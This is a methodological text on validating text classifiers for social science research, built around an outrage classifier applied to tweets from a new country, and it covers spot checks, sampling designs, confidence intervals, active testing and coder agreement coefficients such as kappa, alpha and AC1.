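*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) defines a counterfactual example as a text changed as little as possible to flip its label. Samory and colleagues paid people to remove the sexism from sexist texts this way, for example by changing "women are usually not as smart as men" to "women are usually as smart as men". A logistic regression that scored an F1 of about 0.90 on the original data fell below 0.70 when the edited texts replaced the non-sexist ones. The outrage researcher could do the same with 30 correctly flagged tweets, changing "It's a disgrace that she kept the money" to "It's no disgrace that she kept the money". If the classifier still flags most of the edited tweets, it is probably reacting to the word "disgrace" and not to the judgment.

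Adding such edits to the training data can create a new fault. When Sen and colleagues did this for a BERT sexism classifier, the classifier missed fewer sexist tweets, but its false positive rate on tweets with gendered words rose from 0.16 to 0.37.

Discriminant tests check whether a classifier can separate the category from similar ones. For outrage, the researcher might collect or write 20 texts each of swearing without a moral complaint, grief, and calm disagreement with a policy. A classifier that flags most of them is measuring general negativity. Wang and Song found this kind of failure in all four of their models. Of the 26 HateCheck cases that every model got wrong, 24 were abuse of individuals or other targets outside the protected groups, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck's definition of hate speech excludes such abuse.

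If the researcher finds that the outrage classifier flags ordinary rudeness, the error may come from the training labels, and it is worth checking whether the American coders also labeled rudeness as outrage. Samory and colleagues found a similar problem when they recoded 678 tweets from a dataset of hostile sexism. Their codebook had a separate category for texts that are rude but not sexist, and only 278 of the tweets counted as sexist.

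### Spot checks in the ValiText framework

In *ValiText*, Birkenmaier, Wagner and Lechner (2023) divide the evidence for a text-based measure into three kinds. Substantive evidence concerns the definition of the concept and the design of the study. Structural evidence concerns the model and its output, and external evidence comes from comparing the measure with independent information, mainly human labels. Spot checks and constructed tests provide structural evidence. For supervised classifiers, they recommend inspecting the predictive words, reading the highest-scored texts and analysing errors, while functional and counterfactual tests are optional. They recommend comparing results with human labels for every method, but don't consider external evidence sufficient by itself, because a biased measure can still correlate with an outside criterion.

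Researchers often skip the structural part of validation. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that researchers validated measures made with language models mostly by checking convergent validity, meaning agreement with another measure of the same concept. Six of the papers it reviewed reported no validation for at least one task.

A version of the ValiText checklist from GESIS, a German social science institute, also includes out-of-domain tests, which measure performance on texts from outside the training domain, and discriminant tests. Under the checklist, whether these tests are needed depends on the context. Out-of-domain tests are essential for the outrage researcher because every target tweet is from outside the training domain. The full hand-coding is itself an out-of-domain test.

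A completed checklist may not be accurate. The GESIS example, completed for the study by Samory and colleagues, lists no out-of-domain test, although they tested their models across datasets and reported that the models generalised poorly. Birkenmaier, in a tutorial also titled *ValiText*, acknowledges that researchers who assess their own work may interpret the steps in their favour.

### What a clean result means

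Suppose the reader finds no errors in n tweets drawn at random. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 0.05 gives the highest error rate still compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. With 50 tweets the limit is about 6 percent (5.8 without the approximation), with 100 it is 3 percent, and with 300 it is 1 percent. A single error in 50 raises the limit to about 9 percent.

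The six percent limit applies only to the population that the tweets came from. If the reader drew 50 unflagged tweets and found no outrage, up to 5.8 percent of all unflagged tweets could still express it. In the running example that is 50 of 860 tweets, which is the number the classifier misses and half of all the outrage. About one in twenty researchers who checked this classifier by reading 50 unflagged tweets would therefore find nothing wrong.

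Drawing the 50 from all the tweets, flagged and unflagged, would put a limit on the overall error rate, but only about five of them would express outrage. Even if the classifier caught all five, it could still miss up to 45 percent of outrage tweets, by the formula with n = 5.

The formula for this limit on the error rate assumes that every tweet in the population had the same chance of selection. It therefore does not apply to constructed tests or to texts that the researcher chose for their scores or words. If a researcher checks fifty of the highest-scoring tweets and finds every flag correct, the error rate in the rest of the collection could still have any value.

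### Stop, revise or go on

A researcher learns more from finding errors in a spot check than from finding none. Suppose 10 of the 50 random unflagged tweets express outrage. That suggests about 172 misses among the 860 unflagged tweets, so even if all 140 flags were correct, recall would be only 140/312, or 0.45. Given sampling error, the true share of misses could be as low as 10 percent, but that would still limit recall to about 0.62. If the study needs a recall of 0.80, there is no point in measuring this classifier more precisely.

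| What the reader finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The highest-scored tweets express outrage hardly more often than random ones | Stop, and retrain or replace the classifier |
| Recall is too low for the study even if every flag is correct | Stop, unless a lower threshold solves the problem |
| The reader can't decide on many tweets, or two readers disagree about the same type | Revise the codebook and repeat the check on new tweets |
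| The definition excludes something that local people plainly regard as outrage, or the reverse | Revise the codebook and repeat the check on new tweets |
| Errors mostly involve a few words or one type of text | Record them and go on to the full coding |
| There are few errors or none | Go on to the full coding |

Stopping avoids the work of measuring a classifier that the researcher will replace. It doesn't always avoid hand-coding, because a new classifier may need labelled target tweets for training. In the running example, the reader would most likely find about three misses among the unflagged tweets and many false positives among the flagged ones. Those findings would justify the full coding, with a codebook that has a clear rule for any type of tweet that caused problems.

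## Choosing which texts to hand-code and how many

The coders will read only a small sample of the target tweets, and the researcher will use their labels to draw conclusions about the rest. That works only if every target tweet had a known, nonzero chance of entering the sample. In a simple random sample of 1,000 tweets from 100,000, each tweet has the same 1 percent chance and stands for 100 tweets. The chances may also differ, as long as the researcher records them. A tweet with a 10 percent chance then stands for 10 tweets, and one with a 0.5 percent chance stands for 200.

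If the study covers a whole year and leaves out retweets, the researcher should draw the sample from a list that does the same.

### Keyword samples and high-score samples

Keyword searches find outrage more efficiently than random sampling, since most random tweets contain none, but they can bias estimates of recall. Suppose the researcher codes only tweets with words such as "disgrace" or "shameful". Of the 100 outrage tweets in the running example, suppose 40 contain such a word and the classifier flags 36 of these, because such words were common in the American training tweets. It flags only 14 of the other 60. Recall would be 0.90 in the keyword sample, but true recall is 0.50. Weighting cannot correct this error, because tweets without the keywords had no chance of selection. Most of the hateful tweets in the Nigerian study likewise lacked the search keywords.

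As in the spot check, a random sample of flagged tweets can measure precision but not recall, because it contains none of the tweets the classifier missed. A sample of only the highest-scoring tweets will probably also overstate precision.

Even small exclusions limit the conclusions a sample can support. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) used human coders to check a language model that extracts the recommended interventions from chatbots' mental health advice. The researchers sampled 300 responses but left out any longer than 9,000 characters to limit the coders' workload. The measured agreement may not hold for longer responses, which are presumably harder to code. The researchers also oversampled two types of response to have enough of each, so the sample's raw percentages don't describe all responses.

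### Intervals for the running example

A second random sample of 1,000 target tweets would give slightly different figures. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how far sampling error could have moved an estimate. For a proportion p measured on n tweets, the usual formula is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly when n is small or p is near 0 or 1. If the classifier caught all five outrage tweets in a small sample, for example, the formula would give an interval from 1 to 1. The Wilson interval is safer:

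(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For five out of five, it runs from 0.57 to 1. For the target tweets in the running example, it gives the following.

| Measure | Tweets it is based on | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| False positive rate | 900 | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
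| Precision | 140 | 0.36 | 0.28 to 0.44 |
| Recall | 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

Recall has the widest interval because only the 100 outrage tweets affect it. The interval is still narrow enough that sampling error can't plausibly explain the drop from the source tweets, where recall was 0.80 with an interval from 0.76 to 0.84.

When outrage is rarer, the same amount of coding yields much less. At a prevalence of 1 percent, 1,000 tweets would contain about 10 that express outrage, and if the classifier flagged five of them, the interval for recall would run from 0.24 to 0.76. To estimate a recall of r to within a margin d at prevalence π, the researcher needs roughly

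n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / (d²π)

The next table assumes a recall of 0.50, which requires the most tweets. A recall of 0.80 would require about a third fewer.

| Prevalence | Outrage tweets per 1,000 coded | To code for recall ± 0.10 | To code for recall ± 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 960 | 3,840 |
| 1% | 10 | 9,600 | 38,400 |
| 0.16% | 1 or 2 | 60,000 | 240,000 |

The prevalence in the last row comes from the Nigerian study, where coders found 49 hateful tweets among 30,000. Few projects can pay for that much reading, so researchers who study rare categories usually give some texts a higher chance of selection than others.

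### Stratified samples and weights

To draw a stratified sample, the researcher divides the population into parts, called strata, and samples randomly from each. Suppose another collection has 100,000 tweets, and the classifier flags 5,000 of them as expressing outrage. Coders read 500 of the flagged tweets and 500 of the 95,000 unflagged ones. They find outrage in 200 of the flagged tweets they read and 5 of the unflagged ones.

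| Stratum | Tweets | Coded | Weight | Outrage found | Estimated outrage in stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scored | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Low-scored | 95,000 | 500 | 190 | 5 | 950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | | 205 | 2,950 |

Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 of 100,000 tweets, and coders find 200 positives among 500 flagged tweets and 5 among 500 unflagged ones. Each coded tweet is weighted by the number of tweets in its stratum divided by the number coded, which is 10 for flagged tweets and 190 for unflagged ones. The weighted estimate is 2,000 + 950 = 2,950 positives, a prevalence of 2.95 percent. Without weights, the estimate would be 205 in 1,000, or 20.5 percent. Estimated recall is 2,000/2,950, or about 68 percent, but without weights it would appear to be 200/205, or about 98 percent.

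The recall estimate is much less certain than a sample of 1,000 might suggest, because the number of missed tweets is estimated from only five positives among 500 low-scored tweets. An exact binomial interval for the share of outrage among low-scored tweets runs from 0.33 to 2.3 percent, or about 310 to 2,200 missed tweets in the whole collection. Even if the estimate of 2,000 outrage tweets among the high-scored ones were exactly right, recall could be from about 48 to 87 percent.

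Neyman allocation would have split the 1,000 tweets better. It minimizes the variance of an estimated total by making the number coded in each stratum proportional to N × σ, where N is the size of the stratum and σ is the standard deviation of its labels. For a yes-or-no label, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.49 among the high-scored tweets and 0.10 among the low-scored ones. But the low-scored stratum is 19 times as large, so it should get about 800 of the 1,000. The margins below are approximate and assume that the estimates above are correct.

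| Design | High-scored coded | Low-scored coded | Prevalence (percentage points) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 50 | about 950 | ± 1.0 | ± 0.14 | ± 0.17 |
| Equal split | 500 | 500 | ± 0.9 | ± 0.04 | ± 0.19 |
| Neyman allocation | 200 | 800 | ± 0.7 | ± 0.07 | ± 0.16 |
| Best split for recall | 100 | 900 | ± 0.8 | ± 0.10 | ± 0.15 |

The equal split is excellent for estimating precision but slightly worse than a simple random sample for estimating recall. Hand-coding more flagged tweets does little to improve the recall estimate when most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged ones.

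More strata help if the classifier's scores still carry some information below the threshold. Suppose 700 of the 950 missed tweets are among 10,000 with scores between 0.2 and 0.5, and the other 250 are scattered among the remaining 85,000. If the coders read about 140 high-scored tweets, 310 from the middle band and 550 from the bottom, the margin for recall shrinks to about ± 0.12. The researcher can't know beforehand how many missed tweets are in each band but can guess from a pilot. A poor guess widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

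Score-based sampling replaces strata with a separate chance of selection for each tweet, for example one proportional to its score. Each coded tweet is then weighted by one divided by that chance. This can be efficient, but the largest weights go to the tweets that the classifier scores lowest. If a tweet with a score of 0.005 had a one in 1,000 chance of selection and is coded as expressing outrage, it adds 1,000 to the estimated total, about a third of all the outrage tweets in this collection. Setting a minimum chance of selection for every tweet limits how much any one of them can add.

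Simple random sampling is a sensible default when the category is fairly common, as in the running example. It requires no weights, and other researchers can reuse the sample for other purposes. When the category makes up a few percent of texts or less, it is usually worth stratifying by classifier score and reserving a large part of the coding for low-scoring texts.

### Coder quality and sample size

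All of these intervals account only for sampling error. They don't account for mistakes in the coders' labels, and coding more texts won't correct those mistakes.

*In Validations We Trust?* (Song, Tolochko and colleagues, 2020) used large-scale Monte Carlo simulations to study how imperfect hand-coding affects validation. The simulations repeatedly generated artificial data with known true labels, so the researchers could compare a classifier's real performance with its apparent performance when judged against imperfect coders. They found that a researcher is substantially more likely to misjudge a classifier when nobody has ensured the quality of the coding.

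Coding errors can make even a perfect classifier appear to have low recall. In a simulation by DESTinY, an evidence synthesis project, two coders who each had an 80 percent chance of labelling a document correctly agreed on 67 percent of the documents. If a third coder of the same ability settles the disagreements, about 90 percent of the final labels should be correct (0.8² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.896). Suppose a researcher tests a perfect classifier against such labels for 1,000 tweets, of which 100 express outrage. The coders would recognise about 90 of the 100 outrage tweets but would also label about 94 of the other 900 as outrage. The perfect classifier flags none of those 94, so its recall would seem to be 0.49, almost the same as that of the poor classifier in the running example. Coding 10,000 tweets would narrow the interval around this estimate but would not correct the error.

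Real coders don't make mistakes at random, and if they make the same mistakes as the classifier, its recall can look too high rather than too low. Either way, money is often better spent on training the coders and revising the codebook than on coding another thousand tweets.

Checking how well coders agree also requires a minimum number of texts labelled by at least two of them. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for the qualitative analysis program ATLAS.ti, reproduces figures from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff. With four equally common categories, two coders need at least 139 codings to test, at the 5 percent significance level, whether agreement reaches 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance. The manual also recommends using enough texts to expect five chance agreements on each category. If two coders each labelled a random 10 percent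 of tweets as outrage, they would agree on that label for 1 percent of tweets, so they would need 500 tweets.

### The 1 percent rule

Some researchers set the sample size as a share of the corpus. Chan and Sältzer (2020) describe *oolong*, an R package that helps researchers create hand-coded samples. In a tutorial for the package, Chan cites Song and colleagues for the advice to code at least 1 percent of the data and to require an alpha above 0.7. The package selects 1 percent of the corpus by default, and the manual for the June 2026 version still lists that setting. In the tutorial's example of 2,000 tweets by Donald Trump, the default yields 20 tweets.

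The rule is a poor guide because precision depends almost entirely on the number of texts coded. The table assumes that 10 percent of texts express outrage and that the classifier flags half of those texts.

| Tweets in the corpus | 1 percent | Outrage tweets in the sample | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 2 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
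| 10 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

In the first row the researcher learns practically nothing, and in the last row the coders read far more texts than almost any study could need. The share of the corpus that coders read matters only through the finite population correction, which multiplies the width of the interval by about √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of texts coded and N is the number in the corpus. This factor is 0.995 for a sample of 1 percent, so the correction is worth including only when coders read a large part of the corpus. If they read half of it, the interval is 29 percent narrower.

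*A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a linguistic study of the English verb "consider", starts from the precision that the researcher wants. To measure an accuracy of about 96 percent to within one percentage point, the standard formula with the finite correction requires 1,433 examples from a collection of 50,000 and 1,461 from a collection of 150,000. The share falls from 2.9 to 1.0 percent while the number barely changes. (These examples would measure overall accuracy to within a point, but not recall for a rare category.)

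A sample chosen by the 1 percent rule can still be large enough. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 97,696 posts about the 2024 US election. They had crowd workers label 1,000 random posts and justified that number with simulation evidence that about 1 percent is enough when agreement between coders exceeds 0.7. A thousand posts is reasonable for fairly common categories, but it would be equally reasonable for a corpus of ten million. The rule's agreement threshold is better justified than its percentage, since unreliable labels can undermine a sample of any size.

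### Active testing

Active testing takes score-based sampling a step further by using the labels collected so far to choose the next text. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a second model, the surrogate, to predict the labels that coders would give.
2. Use it to estimate how badly the classifier is likely to do on each text that nobody has coded.
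3. Draw the next text at random, with a higher chance for texts where the expected error is larger.
4. Have the text coded, retrain the surrogate if that is affordable, and repeat.
5. Weight the results to undo the uneven selection.

The last step is essential, because the procedure picks difficult texts on purpose and an unweighted average would make the classifier look worse than it is. If the mth of M coded texts had a probability q of being drawn at that point from a pool of N, its weight is

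v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

When every remaining text has the same chance of being drawn, the weight v is 1. Suppose a researcher plans to code 1,000 of 100,000 tweets. The first tweet drawn gets a weight of about 0.11 if it had ten times the average chance, and about 9.9 if it had a tenth of the average chance.

On image collections, Kossen and colleagues needed between a quarter and a half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. When they used a standard neural network's uncertainty to choose the images, the estimates were worse than with random sampling, probably because the network assigned high confidence to many of its mistakes. A simpler model of a different type worked much better as the surrogate. Choosing texts by the outrage classifier's own scores could make the estimates worse for the same reason.

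*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) uses the surrogate to estimate the classifier's error on every text in the pool, including texts nobody has hand-coded. The estimate depends on the surrogate being accurate, and researchers have little reason to assume that it is in a new country.

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes too much computation with large language models, so Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt as a fixed surrogate. They tested this on several text classification tasks, including hate speech, and typically reduced the error of the performance estimate by 25 to 50 percent compared with random sampling. The surrogate could be much smaller than the model under test. They also devised a way to estimate the error from a single run, but their approximate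 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 88 percent of the time. Active testing did poorly in one case, which they traced to many wrong labels in the dataset. The same problem could arise when coding a concept like outrage, because a method that selects surprising texts will also tend to select the coders' mistakes.

The most recent of these methods uses stratified sampling again. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that the earlier approach did no better than random sampling when models had to write out answers to questions. It sampled few questions on which the surrogate was confident but the tested model was not, and those few got very large weights and dominated the estimate. They instead sorted the questions into five strata by how much the surrogate's answers varied, used the surrogate to approximate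 Neyman allocation, and sampled at random within each stratum. This reduced the mean squared error by up to 28 percent and saved 22.9 percent of the labels on average. They tested the method on benchmark questions, mostly academic ones, so the savings might differ for classifying tweets.

A 23 percent saving would spare the outrage researcher from coding about 230 of 1,000 tweets. That is worthwhile when each label requires an expensive expert, but it may not justify the added complexity for tweets. These methods are also designed to estimate the average error over all texts, which would not reveal the fall in recall in the running example. Dividing the tweets into a few strata by classifier score, and allocating the hand-coding among them to estimate recall well, would probably meet most of the researcher's needs.

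### Separate samples for tuning and testing

Researchers often use hand-coded texts to choose a threshold, or to choose the wording of the prompt if the classifier is a language model. The same texts can't then show how well the chosen version works. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on the 1,000 target tweets, and every prompt has a true recall of 0.50. With 100 outrage tweets, sampling error gives each measured recall a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 prompts would score about 0.59 on average, but only about 0.50 on new tweets. The prompts would actually share many of their errors, so the exaggeration would be smaller. Choosing a single threshold also exaggerates performance, but by even less.

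*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) requires that validation come after the prompt is final, and rules out using the validation texts to improve it. *Curbside Chatbots*, for example, used 100 of its 300 double-coded responses as a development set. The researchers held back the other 200 until they had finished evaluating the first set, then compared them with the model only once.

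The outrage researcher could randomly assign 300 of the 1,000 tweets to tuning and the other 700 to testing. The test set would contain about 70 outrage tweets, and the interval for a recall of 0.50 would widen only slightly, from 0.40–0.60 to 0.39–0.61. If the researcher changes the classifier because it fails the test, the 700 tweets become tuning data and the next version needs a new test sample. Tweets from the spot check belong with the tuning data from the start.

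### Several texts by the same author

The interval formulas assume that each coded tweet provides separate information, which isn't quite true of tweets by the same author. If someone always expresses outrage through sarcasm, the classifier may miss all of that person's outraged tweets, and the tenth miss adds little to what the first nine showed. The same is true of comments under one post or near-copies of one message.

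The usual correction is to divide the number of texts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of texts per author and ρ is the correlation between results for texts by the same author. This gives the effective sample size. Suppose the 100 outrage tweets came from 25 authors with four each, and ρ was 0.4. The design effect would be 2.2, so the 100 tweets would be equivalent to about 45 independent ones, and the interval for recall would widen to about 0.35–0.65.

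Large clusters can substantially reduce the effective sample size even when the correlation within them (ρ) is low. For *SPOT* (2025), a corpus of French Facebook comments, researchers labelled 43,305 comments from 1,061 randomly selected posts, or about 41 per post. If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be about 3, and the comments would be equivalent to about 14,500 independent ones. That is still enough for most purposes, but with the same ρ, 1,000 comments drawn from 25 posts would be equivalent to only about 340.

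A simple random sample from a large collection usually avoids most of this. The election posts that Wang and colleagues collected came from 58,824 users, with fewer than two posts each on average, so few authors would appear more than once in a sample of 1,000 unless some accounts were very prolific. The researcher can check by counting the distinct authors in the sample. If many repeat, the researcher can instead draw authors at random, code one tweet from each and weight it by the number of tweets that author wrote. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the sample and compute the interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws authors with replacement, takes all of their tweets each time and recalculates recall. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

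## Measuring agreement among coders and with the classifier

Once the coders have labelled the sample, the researcher can compare their labels with one another to see how consistently they applied the codebook, and compare the classifier's labels with the coders' final ones to see how well it reproduces their judgment. Researchers use the same coefficients for both comparisons, so readers need to know which one a figure comes from.

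### The coefficients

Percent agreement is the share of texts that two coders label the same way:

p_o = (texts both call outrage + texts neither calls outrage) / all texts

If one of the two "coders" is the classifier, this is the same as accuracy.

Two people who labelled tweets at random would still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 correct for this with the same formula:

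coefficient = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The coefficients differ in how they define p_e. In the table, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of texts that the two coders label as outrage, and p̄ is their average.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement, p_e | Assumption about chance | When it applies |
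|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | Each coder labels at random, at their own rate | Two coders who both label every text |
| Krippendorff's alpha | p̄² + (1 − p̄)² | Both coders draw labels at random from one shared pool | Any number of coders, missing labels, ordered categories |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p̄(1 − p̄) | Coders are sure about some texts and toss a coin for the rest | Two or more coders; its supporters prefer it when one category is rare |

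These formulas are for two coders and two categories. Alpha also has a small-sample correction, which replaces p_o with (1 − 1/2n)p_o + 1/2n, where n is the number of texts. With 1,000 texts, it makes almost no difference. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, explain the formula for AC1. Kilem Gwet, who devised it, estimated the share of texts on which coders guess as 4p̄(1 − p̄), which is 1 when the categories are equally common and close to 0 when one is rare. Two coders guessing at random between two categories agree half the time, so chance agreement is half of that share.

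The intraclass correlation (ICC) is used for numerical ratings, such as outrage on a scale from 1 to 7, and for averages of several coders' labels. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the texts rather than from differences between coders or random error. ICC(2,8), for example, is the reliability of the average of eight raters. The 2 means the researchers treat the eight as a random sample of possible raters, and a 3 would mean they are interested only in those eight.

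### Why kappa falls and AC1 rises in the running example

| | Source tweets | Target tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Share labelled outrage by coders | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Share labelled outrage by classifier | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Percent agreement | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.524 | 0.788 |
| **Kappa** | **0.71** | **0.34** |
| Chance agreement for alpha | 0.524 | 0.789 |
| **Alpha** | **0.71** | **0.34** |
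| Chance agreement for AC1 | 0.476 | 0.211 |
| **AC1** | **0.73** | **0.82** |

For the target tweets, chance agreement for kappa is 0.10 × 0.14 + 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.788. Most of this is the agreement on "no outrage" that would be expected if the coders and the classifier assigned labels at random at these rates. The maximum possible agreement beyond chance is therefore 0.212, and the actual agreement beyond chance is 0.072, or 34 percent of that. AC1 moves in the opposite direction because its formula assumes that coders seldom guessed when the labels are lopsided, so it deducts less for chance.

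The coefficients differ this much only when one category is much more common than the other. In AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, Gwet gives an example where two raters use both categories about equally often and agree on 75 of 100 cases, which gives a kappa of 0.51 and an AC1 of 0.50.

Kappa falls from 0.71 to 0.34 in the target country because prevalence changes and recall drops, and the coefficient alone doesn't separate the two effects. If recall had stayed at 0.80, the change in prevalence would have lowered kappa to 0.53. The loss of recall accounts for the rest of the drop. That loss has little effect on AC1, which is 0.82 and would have been 0.86 with the higher recall. A program that never flags anything would have an AC1 of 0.89, higher than the classifier's, but a kappa of zero.

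Kappa can't show what kind of errors a classifier makes either. Suppose a more cautious classifier flags only 30 of the 1,000 target tweets and is right about 24 of them.

| | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier in the running example | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| More cautious classifier | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

A journalist looking for examples of outrage would much prefer the cautious classifier, while someone who needs to find most of the outrage would prefer the less cautious one. Researchers should therefore report precision and recall with any agreement coefficient, and ideally the four cell counts, from which readers can calculate all of these measures.

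### The dispute over kappa at low prevalence

Coders can agree on most texts and still have a low kappa or alpha. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three coders labelled texts for 14 political science studies. For a study of fiscal policy, pairs of coders agreed on 88 percent of texts on average, and alpha was 0.73. For a study of commercial issues, where the category was rare, they agreed on 90 percent, but alpha was only 0.37.

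Critics call this the kappa paradox. Suppose two coders each label 95 percent of tweets correctly, whether or not the tweets express outrage, and make their mistakes independently.

| Prevalence | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | How often one coder confirms the other's "outrage" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90.5% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 88% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 66% |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 19% |

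The coders are equally skilled in every row, so critics object that something outside the coders' control lowers their kappa. Gwet also argues that kappa's formula for chance agreement has no clear meaning unless the coders label independently of the texts, which good coders don't do.

The last column supports kappa's defenders. At a prevalence of 1 percent, when one coder labels a tweet as outrage, the other usually disagrees. These labels would be a poor basis for measuring recall, despite an AC1 of 0.89. Vach and Gerke add that AC1 can be high even when two raters' labels are not associated. In their most extreme example, two raters each label 90 percent of cases positive but never both label the same case negative. They agree on 80 percent of cases, the lowest figure possible at those rates, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

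*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) provides the best experimental evidence against kappa. Over 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, so the researchers knew the right answers and could estimate how much agreement came from guessing. They assembled these judgments into 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings and defined true reliability as percent agreement minus agreement by guessing. Percent agreement explained 84 percent of the variation in true reliability, AC1 explained 72 percent, and kappa and alpha explained 31 percent each. In the sessions where 99 percent of the items belonged to one category, true reliability averaged 0.56, while kappa averaged 0.04.

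This result follows partly from the definition of true reliability, which was itself calculated from percent agreement. The definition also gives full credit for agreement on the common category. That may suit someone who cares about all labels equally, but a researcher studying a rare category needs to know whether coders can recognise the rare cases. A session with only one such case in 100 items could provide very little evidence of that.

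For coding outrage, alpha or kappa seems the better choice, but both depend on the prevalence of outrage as well as on skill. A lower kappa in a new country therefore doesn't by itself show that the coders or the classifier are worse there. Reporting how often coders confirm one another's "outrage" labels makes a low value much easier to interpret.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.80 as good and 0.67 as acceptable. Both figures come from Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha. He advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. These thresholds are conventions, and no calculation shows that conclusions become safe at 0.80.

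On another common scale, by Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". They acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. They wrote the scale for kappa, but other researchers have applied it to AC1, including Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*. Vach and Gerke object to this, and the running example shows why, because the classifier's agreement with the coders on the target tweets would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

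Coders also have to be more accurate to reach a fixed cut-off when the category is rare. In the example above, coders who are right 95 percent of the time reach a kappa of 0.80 at a prevalence of 40 percent. At a prevalence of 10 percent, they would have to be right about 98 percent of the time to reach the same kappa.

An alpha above 0.80 doesn't guarantee that the labels are valid, since coders may share a misreading, or that coders agree equally well on every topic or in every country. Data with an alpha just below a cut-off may still be useful. Coders for *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master’s Theses* had an alpha of 0.66 on whether a thesis reported an effect size, mainly because they disagreed about whether a correlation counted as one. One more rule would probably have settled most of those cases.

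Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, suggest deriving a threshold from the task. They took 300 time measurements by experts, added known amounts of error to create 4,900 simulated evaluators, and used these to relate agreement to the size of the errors. The outrage researcher could similarly change labels at random in the hand-coded sample and see how alpha and the study's main result change together. The lowest alpha at which the result still holds would be a better threshold than 0.67, although random changes can't reproduce a misreading that all the coders share.

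### Whether coder agreement limits the classifier

If people agree only moderately about a category, it seems unreasonable to expect a program to agree with them any better. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, tested this idea on 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages. Eighty-three native speakers labelled most of the tweets as negative, neutral or positive, and coders labelled some tweets twice. The researchers then trained classifiers on growing numbers of tweets and compared their performance with agreement between coders, using a version of alpha that penalises confusing negative with positive more than confusing either with neutral. They also analysed datasets from their earlier projects, and the table includes two of these.

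| Texts | Alpha between coders | Alpha of classifier with coders |
|---|---|---|
| Italian Facebook comments | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| English tweets | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Polish tweets | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Environmental tweets | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Slovenian tweets | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Bulgarian tweets | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The Polish classifier stopped improving after about 150,000 tweets, just below the coders' level. The English one was still improving at 90,000, which suggests that more training data would have narrowed its gap with the coders. Mozetič and colleagues conclude that agreement between coders is an approximate upper bound on a classifier's performance, except when alpha is below 0.4, where they consider agreement a poor guide to the task's difficulty.

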